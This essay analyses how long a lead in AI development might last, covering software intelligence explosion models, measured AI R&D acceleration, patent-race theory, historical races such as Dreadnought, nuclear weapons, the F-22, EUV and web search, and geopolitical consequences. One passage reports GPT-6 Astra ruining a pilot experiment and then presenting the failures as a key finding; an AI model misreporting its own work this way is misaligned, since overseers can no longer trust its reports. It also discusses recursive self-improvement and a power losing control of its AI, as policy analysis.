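Getting more chips takes time and money, but a better model can start work on its successor immediately. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) analyse what happens if AI systems become able to do every task involved in improving AI. They hold the number of chips constant and let only the software improve, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around the model.

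They begin with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and doubling the system's efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies write them in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the third takes a little over a month, and progress keeps accelerating. On these assumptions, progress would become infinite after eight months, so something outside the example would have to stop the acceleration.

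Ideas get harder to find in both cases. What matters is whether they get harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Eth and Davidson measure this with a parameter *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. As an equation,

$$\frac{S}{S_0}=\left(\frac{R}{R_0}\right)^{r}$$

where *S* is the level of software, *R* is cumulative research effort, and *S*₀ and *R*₀ are their starting values. Doubling the software takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers, or researchers twice as productive, are now available to do it. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

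$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

The value *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Whenever *r* is above 1, progress accelerates without any new hardware. If *r* is 3, for example, each doubling of software takes 37% less time than the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson take their main estimate of *r* from Epoch AI's work on computer vision. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models.

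This is only moderate evidence that *r* is above 1, because the range also includes values at which progress would slow down. The number of authors is a rough measure of effort because it ignores changes in their ability and in the compute they had for experiments. Epoch also measured the compute needed to train a model, whereas the toy example depends on how many copies of a model the same chips can run. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running models have become more efficient at similar rates, and that developers can use more efficient training to build more capable AI researchers instead of running more of them.

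### The same lag, a much larger gap

Faster research can greatly increase a leader's advantage even if the lag in months stays the same. If two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has twice as much as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much (2⁶).

The ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's rises from 2 to 64 over six months, because the leader enters the fast period six months before the follower. During that time, the leader's effective compute doubles every month, while the follower's still doubles every six months. Halfway through, the leader has about 11 times as much. Once the follower also speeds up, the ratio stays at 64. If the leader later returns to the slower rate, the follower has six more months of fast growth, which brings the ratio back to 2.

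The next table applies Eth and Davidson's equation to the same pair. In month 0 the leader fully automates its research, and its software's first doubling takes one month. The follower reaches the same point six months later. Both have the same number of chips, and neither gets more.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Leader's advantage in software at month 6 | At month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 14 times | 3.3 times |
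| 0.8 | 19% longer | 21 times | 5.5 times |
| 1.0 | The same time | 64 times | 64 times |
| 1.4 | 18% less time | No limit in the equation after 5.6 months | – |
| 2.4 | 33% less time | No limit after 3.0 months | – |

Even when *r* is below 1, the leader gets a large temporary advantage. This could matter a great deal if the leader can do something decisive with it in those months, but little if customers simply wait for the follower. When *r* is 1.4, a follower six months behind automates its research only after the leader's software has reached the physical limit that ends the process. The equation doesn't specify how high that limit is, so we can't use it to calculate how large the final gap would be.

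*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, tries to estimate the size of such an acceleration. It also accounts for the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns to running many AI researchers in parallel. According to a summary of the paper, they guess there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years.

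If AI progress sped up evenly, so that three years of progress at today's pace took one year, a follower six months behind would trail by a year and a half of progress at today's pace. At 14 points a year on the ECI, that gap would be 21 points instead of 7, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If ten years of progress took one year, the gap would be 70 points. These conversions are only a rough guide because they assume that the index remains meaningful far beyond any model it has measured.

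The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses to set the model's parameters, has a slower and more gradual acceleration. It starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends, at full speed, 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan represents the leader's progress over this period as

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where *F* runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, *K* is the leader's total compute, *x* is the share it spends on capability research, and φ is the productivity of research with a model at level *F*. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that ε is one half, so it takes four times as much research compute to double the pace. Research productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones. The leader then takes about 15 months to get halfway and three months to do the rest.

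The table uses this equation to compare the leader with a developer on the same path six months behind. The comparison leaves out copying, which would bring the follower closer.

| Months since the leader automated machine-learning engineering | Leader's progress between milestones | Follower's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 12 | 29% | 10% |
| 15 | 49% | 18% |
| 18 | 100% | 29% |

When the leader finishes, the follower has covered less than a third of the distance but needs only six more months to finish. The tenfold rise in research productivity causes much of this gap. If better models didn't speed up research at all, and growing compute still brought the leader to the end in 18 months, the follower would have covered 55% of the distance by then. The tenfold figure is Gan's assumption, and nobody has measured it over the range the model covers.

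### What could keep the followers close

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose research output rises with the square root of the number of AI researchers and the square root of the compute available for experiments. A hundred times as many researchers sharing the same experimental compute would then produce only ten times as much research. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2, and Epoch's central estimate is 1.4.

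Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the software improvement that doubles the AI workforce also doubles the number of experiments the chips can run, research output doubles as well, and *r* again needs only to exceed 1. This reply works if small experiments predict the results of a large training run. If the benefits of the best methods appear only at full scale, as in Forethought's example, experiments will still need a lot of compute and the objection is much harder to answer.

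Training time also limits a leader, which can't improve its model every month if each new version takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs. A fourfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to about three weeks. But a developer that uses the whole gain to finish sooner doesn't get a better model, so it has to divide the gain between speed and capability. Some improvements, such as better tools around a model, need no new training run.

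Research also includes steps that AI may speed up less than programming. A comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, gives a simple example. If a team spends half its time on programming and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant programming would at most double the team's output. Programming ten times as fast would multiply output by only 1.8. This limit would no longer apply if AI learned to do the other half, so the objection depends on how well AI can choose problems and interpret results.

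Leaks help followers less during a rapid acceleration, because a stolen or copied idea goes out of date sooner. Suppose a follower needs three months to turn the leader's idea into a working model. In that time, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles every six months, but by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. A leader whose AI does most of the research may also need fewer employees who know its secrets, and it can keep its best model to itself.

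Followers will also automate their research, and they can even use the leader's own AI researchers if they buy access to its best model. This is a good reason to doubt that only one company would accelerate. But in the table for Eth and Davidson's equation, the leader still gets a large advantage even though the follower automates everything six months later. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be in a worse position, since it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers at the same efficiency.

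Returns may also fall as software improves. *r* has to fall eventually, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of possible programs and signals can't cross a chip faster than physics allows. Eth and Davidson don't know whether this would happen before or after extraordinary progress. A low ceiling on software progress favours followers, who catch up while the leader is stuck, but a high one could let the leader stay far ahead for long enough to secure its position.

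### How well AI does research now

AI models have become very good at research tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of 20 November, that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Half of the time, the best public models now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, though METR has since added harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. At this rate, a developer six months behind the leader has a model that can manage tasks about a third as long.

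Models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

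Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. GPT-6 Astra spoiled a pilot experiment by capping the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch has handed some of its routine chart-making to AI, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

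Epoch's next round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This matters for automated research because AI that can't tell which of two results is better can't reliably choose which ideas to pursue.

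On the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. Anthropic may therefore have a lead at realistic work that the index doesn't show, and that lead could speed up its own research. But Epoch drew the tasks from a single organisation, and the ranking could be different at a company that trains models.

AI can speed up researchers' work without replacing them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much faster its models were improving, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure of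 this figure.

The measured acceleration depends on the choice of models and method. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and other reasonable choices give from 1.1 to 2.9 times for Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's gain may come from catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's best public model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's on the ECI in November 2025 and 0.8 points ahead in June 2026. But that swing amounts to less than four months of progress, so it can't explain most of the extra year.

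Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that might speed up its competitors. It evidently believes it knows something its rivals could use, as one would expect of a company trying to keep a lead from spreading.

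Commentators disagree about how surprising the result is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it roughly matches what the companies' earlier statements implied and is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured doubling of speed doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because that would require each improvement in the models to speed up research by at least as much as the last.

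If only the leader doubled its speed, it would soon be hard to catch. Suppose it starts six months ahead and the follower's pace doesn't change. After a year, the backward-looking lag would have risen only to nine months, but the follower would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. Public models don't yet show a leader pulling away like this. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 and roughly level on the ECI in November. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, either OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, which leaves both explanations open.

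Progress at the top of the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. No company pulled away as a result, partly because DeepSeek published a simple way to train reasoning models. Rivals have since matched OpenAI's main records sooner than they matched GPT-4. An acceleration driven by AI systems doing research would be harder to copy, because a follower would need an equally good model and enough chips to run many copies of it.

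Internal data from AI companies could show whether one is accelerating alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google published the same measurements, outsiders could compare the companies' research before the results appeared in released models.

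## What earlier technology races show

Whether a lead lasts depends partly on whether the followers keep trying to catch up. Economists have studied that decision in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets most or all of the reward. A follower that expects to lose has good reason to stop spending, and if it does, a small lead becomes permanent even though the follower could have caught up.

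### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when this happens. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two firms that both carry on to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier, and because both gain experience at the same rate, the late starter never has the better odds. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and the follower would then have to quit at a loss. Both firms foresee this, so the follower quits at the start. The economists call this ε-preemption, because a head start of any size is enough.

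The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, either by getting lucky in an early stage of the research or by speeding up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues model the second possibility, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose the prize is $100 million. In each period a firm can take one step for $8 million, take two for $20 million, or stop, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. The leader has three steps left.

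| Follower's position | Follower's choice | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps |
| One step behind | Quits (90%) or takes two steps (10%) | One step (67%) or two (33%) |
| Two or more behind | Quits | One step |

When the follower is one step behind, both firms need to be unpredictable. If the leader knew that the follower would quit, it would save money by taking single steps, and the follower could then draw level with a double step. Being level with two steps left is worth $30 million to each firm, which is half the prize minus the cost of one more double step. The leader takes a single step two-thirds of the time, so a double step earns the follower $20 million on average, the same as it costs. The follower draws level only about 6% of the time. A follower two steps behind quits, because even a double step would leave it trailing.

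Two firms that each start three steps from the finish spend a combined $80 million competing for a $100 million prize. A firm with no rival would spend $24 million. When the firms can check on each other more often, a smaller lead is enough to end the race.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that effort rises as the gap narrows and that the leader tries harder than the follower. Leads should therefore tend to grow. Laboratory experiments support only part of this. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players tried hardest on average when tied. But in Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not come close to monopoly as the gap widened.

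The prediction can also reverse if old research keeps paying off. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, writes a firm's chance of success at any moment as

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

where *u* is its current research effort, *z* is the knowledge it has built up, λ and γ set how much each of these matters, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it accumulates. A leader with a lot of knowledge can ease off and still have a good chance of success, so the follower eventually works harder. Doraszelski gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera challenged it in 1998.

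In many industries, firms improve their products step after step, with no final prize. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) assumes that a laggard must draw level before it can compete for the lead. If two firms sell identical products at equal cost, price competition leaves both with no profit. A firm whose costs are 20% lower than its rival's can keep 20% of the industry's revenue as profit. Getting ahead therefore brings profit immediately, while drawing level only brings a chance to get ahead later. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation usually speeds up progress because it leaves more firms level with their rivals and eager to get ahead, but a lot of imitation slows progress because no firm keeps the reward for long.

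AI companies have so far behaved more like the firms in these step-by-step models than like followers that quit at once. Moonshot kept training new models when it was five months behind, and Meta, xAI and Amazon continued without ever leading. A company in second place can still sell its AI model, and it can't see what its rivals haven't released. The models with a single prize would become more relevant if companies came to believe that the first to automate AI research would win everything. A follower that believed this and could not leapfrog the leader would have little reason to continue.

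### Battleships and bombs

Britain's Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, was faster and better protected than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany took three to five years to match it, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). The first German equivalent, Nassau, entered service in October 1909 but had older piston engines instead of turbines like Dreadnought's. Germany's first battleship with turbines followed in 1912.

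Germany had little access to British technology and made poor use of what it had. Its navy knew of the new type of battleship from 1903 but kept developing older designs until late 1905. But its industry could switch to building warships. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. According to Gilli and Gilli, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

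Britain kept its naval superiority by building more ships, and had 37 modern battleships and battlecruisers at Jutland to Germany's 21. But Dreadnought had made older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. A breakthrough can therefore help a follower by reducing the value of what the leader has already built.

The American lead in atomic bombs lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. By then, Soviet spies had copied a great deal of American work. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American classified reports in the secret service's safes after the war. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design.

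Even with the reports, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium, and its first production reactor did not start until June 1948. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a country needs, including chemists, electronics specialists, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

Bomb-makers also need tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the world could therefore partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the last generation of designers retire. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but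 the laboratory needed several thousand staff. Gilli and Gilli report that, decades later, the United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a warhead material called Fogbank, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

The United States led in hydrogen bombs for nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a match. Its first hydrogen device, tested on 1 November 1952, exploded with a force of about 10 megatons but was far too large for an aircraft to carry. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that got part of its force from fusion. It first tested a two-stage bomb, the type that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, in November 1955, three years after the American test. Spying helped the Soviet Union less this time, because the early American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on did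 not work.

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The United States did not use its monopoly on the bomb to stop the Soviet programme by force. Its stockpile was small at first, with nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and a war against the Soviet Union would have been terrible even with a monopoly. The United States thus had several years' head start in an extraordinarily powerful weapon and did not use it to dominate the world, but a leader with a larger advantage or different aims might act differently.

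### Why a stealth fighter took longer to copy

The United States put its F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, and China followed with the J-20 in 2017. Like Nassau, the J-20 started out with weaker engines than its designers wanted. 19FortyFive reports that the WS-15, the engine China developed for it, reached the production line at the start of 2026. China took about twelve years to field a similar aircraft and about twenty to start producing it with the intended engine. Germany took about three and six years for the equivalent steps.

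China had far better access to the leader's technology than Germany did. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. By one estimate Gilli and Gilli cite, China's J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and the American F-22 about $143 million. China therefore saved at most 30% per aircraft, and the J-20 was less capable.

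Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-22 on 1.7 million. The more parts there are, the more ways they can interfere with one another. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

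This complexity makes copying harder in two ways. A follower needs specialised laboratories, tools and staff before it can use a stolen design, and civilian factories no longer have them. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, and no one person has more than a fraction of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American stealth fighter, so a spy or defector could give away only a small part of what the engineers collectively knew.

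Complexity convincingly explains much of the delay, but two cases are too few to establish how much. When China began the project, its experience was mainly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it spent some of those twenty years building up an ordinary aircraft industry.

Gilli and Gilli wrote when China had few J-20s. A country that is slow to copy a technology can still overtake the leader in numbers if the leader stops building. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) compares China's fleet with the 187 F-22s the United States built. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimates that China was producing about 120 J-20s a year by 2025, according to 19FortyFive. The United States ended F-22 production in 2011, and Gilli and Gilli report that restarting it would cost about $10 billion. However, the comparison leaves out more than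 a thousand F-35s, and Balestrieri considers Chinese pilots less capable than American ones.

The race to build the next generation of fighters may be closer. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon reports that China began testing two more advanced fighters in December 2024 and could have them operational by 2035.

### Lithography and web search

Lithography machines print the patterns of circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It delivered early ones in 2010, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass production around 2019. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which had once been ahead of ASML in lithography, did not bring a rival EUV machine to market.

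Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each seller's percentage market share. A market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Leading-edge lithography has only one seller, so it scores 10,000.

The principles of EUV are public, but rivals lack ASML's network of suppliers and its experience of making everything work together. ASML buys extremely precise mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The lasers hit about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light. ASML and its suppliers developed these parts together for years, and customers helped pay for the work. ASML used its lead to develop a more precise generation of EUV machines and shipped the first in 2023, so a rival that copied the older machines would still be behind.

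The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Chinese chipmakers have also used older machines to print a pattern in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. So even a complete monopoly on a technology may not stop rivals from making some of the products that usually depend on it.

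Google built a lasting lead in web search even though it was founded in 1998, three years after AltaVista opened to the public. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published the main idea behind their ranking method, which treats a link to a page as a sign of the page's importance. Competitors could copy that idea, but not Google's record of what its users searched for and which results they clicked. This record is especially useful for rare searches, where a smaller search engine has few examples to learn from.

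Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 with plenty of money and skilled engineers, but Google kept about 90% of the American market. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally. The court found that Google had paid more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to make its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. Scale improved Google's product, but these contracts also kept users away from competitors, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

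A company can lead one market for decades and still be late to the next. Search revenue helped Google pay for AI research, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable public product.

### The first inventor and the best adopter

In these races, a leader and a follower tried to build the same thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why some countries gained more than others from whole industrial revolutions. He argues that how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, one that can improve many industries, matters more than whether it dominates the newest industries, a common explanation for why countries rise.

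The British chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by the eve of the First World War German companies made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States still became the leading economy, so leadership in new industries did not decide which country came out ahead. Ding credits America's wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which raised productivity in making everything from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, though Germany was stronger in much of advanced science.

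Ding finds the same pattern in the other two industrial revolutions he studies. In Britain's first industrial revolution, he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery and the mechanics who could build and repair it than to cotton exports. In the late twentieth century, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics but did not become the leading economy. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more software engineers.

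These cases are good evidence that a country can dominate a new industry without gaining the most from the wider technology, but weaker evidence that adoption alone explains economic leadership. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. Ding picks the important general-purpose technologies with hindsight, whereas governments have to guess which ones will matter.

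Countries have historically been slow to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

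The 45-year average is not a forecast for AI, because it includes technologies such as railways and electricity, which needed new tracks or power lines, and poor countries that adopted them very late. It also measures how long a country took to start using a technology, and most of its businesses may start much later. American factories, for instance, could buy electric power from the 1880s, but electric motors did not provide more than half of their mechanical power until around 1920. Factory owners gained most after they rearranged their buildings, because a separate motor on each machine let them place machines in the order of the work.

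### What made the leads last

Four conditions help explain why some of these leads lasted longer than others. Tacit knowledge slows down followers who have only documents to work from. Specialised suppliers give a leader parts or tools that a follower can't buy elsewhere. When the leader keeps improving its technology, even a perfect copy is out of date by the time a follower finishes it. With returns to scale in use, each additional user helps the leader improve its product or lower its costs.

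The table scores each case on these conditions, with AI models, chips and applications below. The scores are rough judgements.

| Technology | Length of lead | Tacit knowledge | Specialised suppliers | Moving target | Returns to scale in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | 3 years, or 6 with turbines | Low | Low | Medium | None |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Medium | Medium | Low | None |
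| Hydrogen bomb | 9 months to 3 years | Medium | Medium | Low | None |
| F-22 | 12 years, or 20 with the intended engine | High | High | Medium | Low |
| EUV lithography | At least 7 years in mass production | High | High | High | Medium |
| Web search | More than 20 years | Medium | Low | High | High |
| AI models | Months | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| AI chips | Years | High | High | High | High |
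| AI applications | Varies | Low | Low | Medium | Varies |

The longest leads scored high on at least two conditions, but none was necessary. Google did not need rare suppliers, and the F-22 gained little from having many users. The atomic bomb scores low on the moving target because a bomb that works is still useful even if the other side has a better one.

AI models resemble search engines in that the leaders improve them constantly and learn from their users. The comparison fails where users can easily switch, since a software company can send the same request to several models and compare the answers. AI models also resemble fighter jets in that building them takes thousands of small engineering decisions. But a model's weights are a file, and a thief who copied it would have a working model, whereas 50 terabytes of aircraft data did not give China a working F-22.

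This difference helps to reconcile Gilli and Gilli with Abiri's view that leads in AI won't last because software spreads so easily. Gilli and Gilli found software to be among the hardest parts of a fighter to copy, because it has to work perfectly with one particular aircraft. A language model runs on any large enough group of suitable chips. So Abiri is right about copying a finished model, but Gilli and Gilli's argument may hold for a weapon that contains an AI model. It may also hold for the skill of training the next model, though DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which suggests that this skill is easier to acquire than that of building jet engines.

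AI chips are the closest match to lithography, and they depend on it. Akimitsu gives advanced chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, a concentration score of 8,100 because a single firm does nearly 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. The use of frontier AI models scores only about 1,150, the same as a market of roughly nine equal companies. These scores measure market shares at one time, not how long a newcomer would need to catch up. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also benefits from wide use, because programmers have spent almost two decades writing software for its chips.

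The comparison with stealth fighters fits chips less well. A developer that can't get the best chips can link a larger number of worse ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering work. An air force can't combine two easily detected fighters into a stealthy one. A lead in chips may therefore raise a follower's costs without stopping it.

AI applications are more like the machine tools in Ding's account. Many firms can build them from models they buy, and the gains depend on how well hospitals, factories and offices use them. Returns to scale vary by application. Having many users may greatly improve a coding assistant, but processing one company's invoices does little to improve a tool for other companies. Electricity is a poor comparison for delivery, because AI applications reach customers through phones and computers they already own. It may be a better comparison for the later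 stage, when a business has to rearrange its work as factory owners rearranged their machines.

The historical cases are not a random sample, and they probably exaggerate how long a typical lead lasts. Historians have written much more about the atomic bomb than about products that several companies matched within weeks. The cases also leave out followers that gave up early, as the theory predicts some will, because a race with only one remaining competitor attracts little attention. EUV and web search are in the table partly because their leads lasted, and the full length of both leads is unknown because they are still continuing. Comin and Hobijn's larger sample reduces this bias but does not remove it, because it contains only technologies that succeeded.

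## What each pattern means for competition between countries

A lead in AI could be more or less useful than America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, depending on how quickly a government can turn the lead into military or economic power and on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### If one country pulls ahead

Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that American military and economic leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier". The military argument is that a country with much better AI could find flaws in its rivals' software and design new weapons faster than they could respond. The economic argument is that it could produce far more research and software and spend part of the extra income on its armed forces.

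Nobody knows how many months ahead in AI a country would need to be to gain a decisive military advantage, and the answer differs by weapon. A model that finds and exploits software flaws could be useful within days, so a six-month lead might be enough for a devastating cyberattack. New missiles or drones need factories, which usually take years to build, and by then a rival six months behind would have similar designs. The leader would also have to prevent retaliation, because a country whose computer networks have failed can still launch nuclear missiles from submarines.

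A temporary lead is worth little unless the leader can use it while it lasts. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The follower then has nobody to copy and slows down. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

Rivals may act against a leading country before they know how much its lead is worth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that other powers would sabotage a project that seemed likely to give one country control. They would have reason to even if they trusted that country's intentions, because it might lose control of its own AI. They could start with covert cyberattacks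 on a training run and, if those failed, bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. In the resulting standoff, each power refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage it. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch. AI improves gradually, and a company can keep its best model secret, as Anthropic did for weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never close to dominance. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Still, the incentive to attack the leader seems real, and it grows as governments become more convinced that a short lead will decide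 everything.

### If capability spreads

When two countries have models of similar quality, the one that uses them more widely can gain more. Suppose the newest model makes firms that adopt it 10% more productive, and a model six months older makes them 9% more productive. A country where 30% of the economy uses the newest model gains 3% in productivity, while one where half of the economy uses the older model gains 4.5%.

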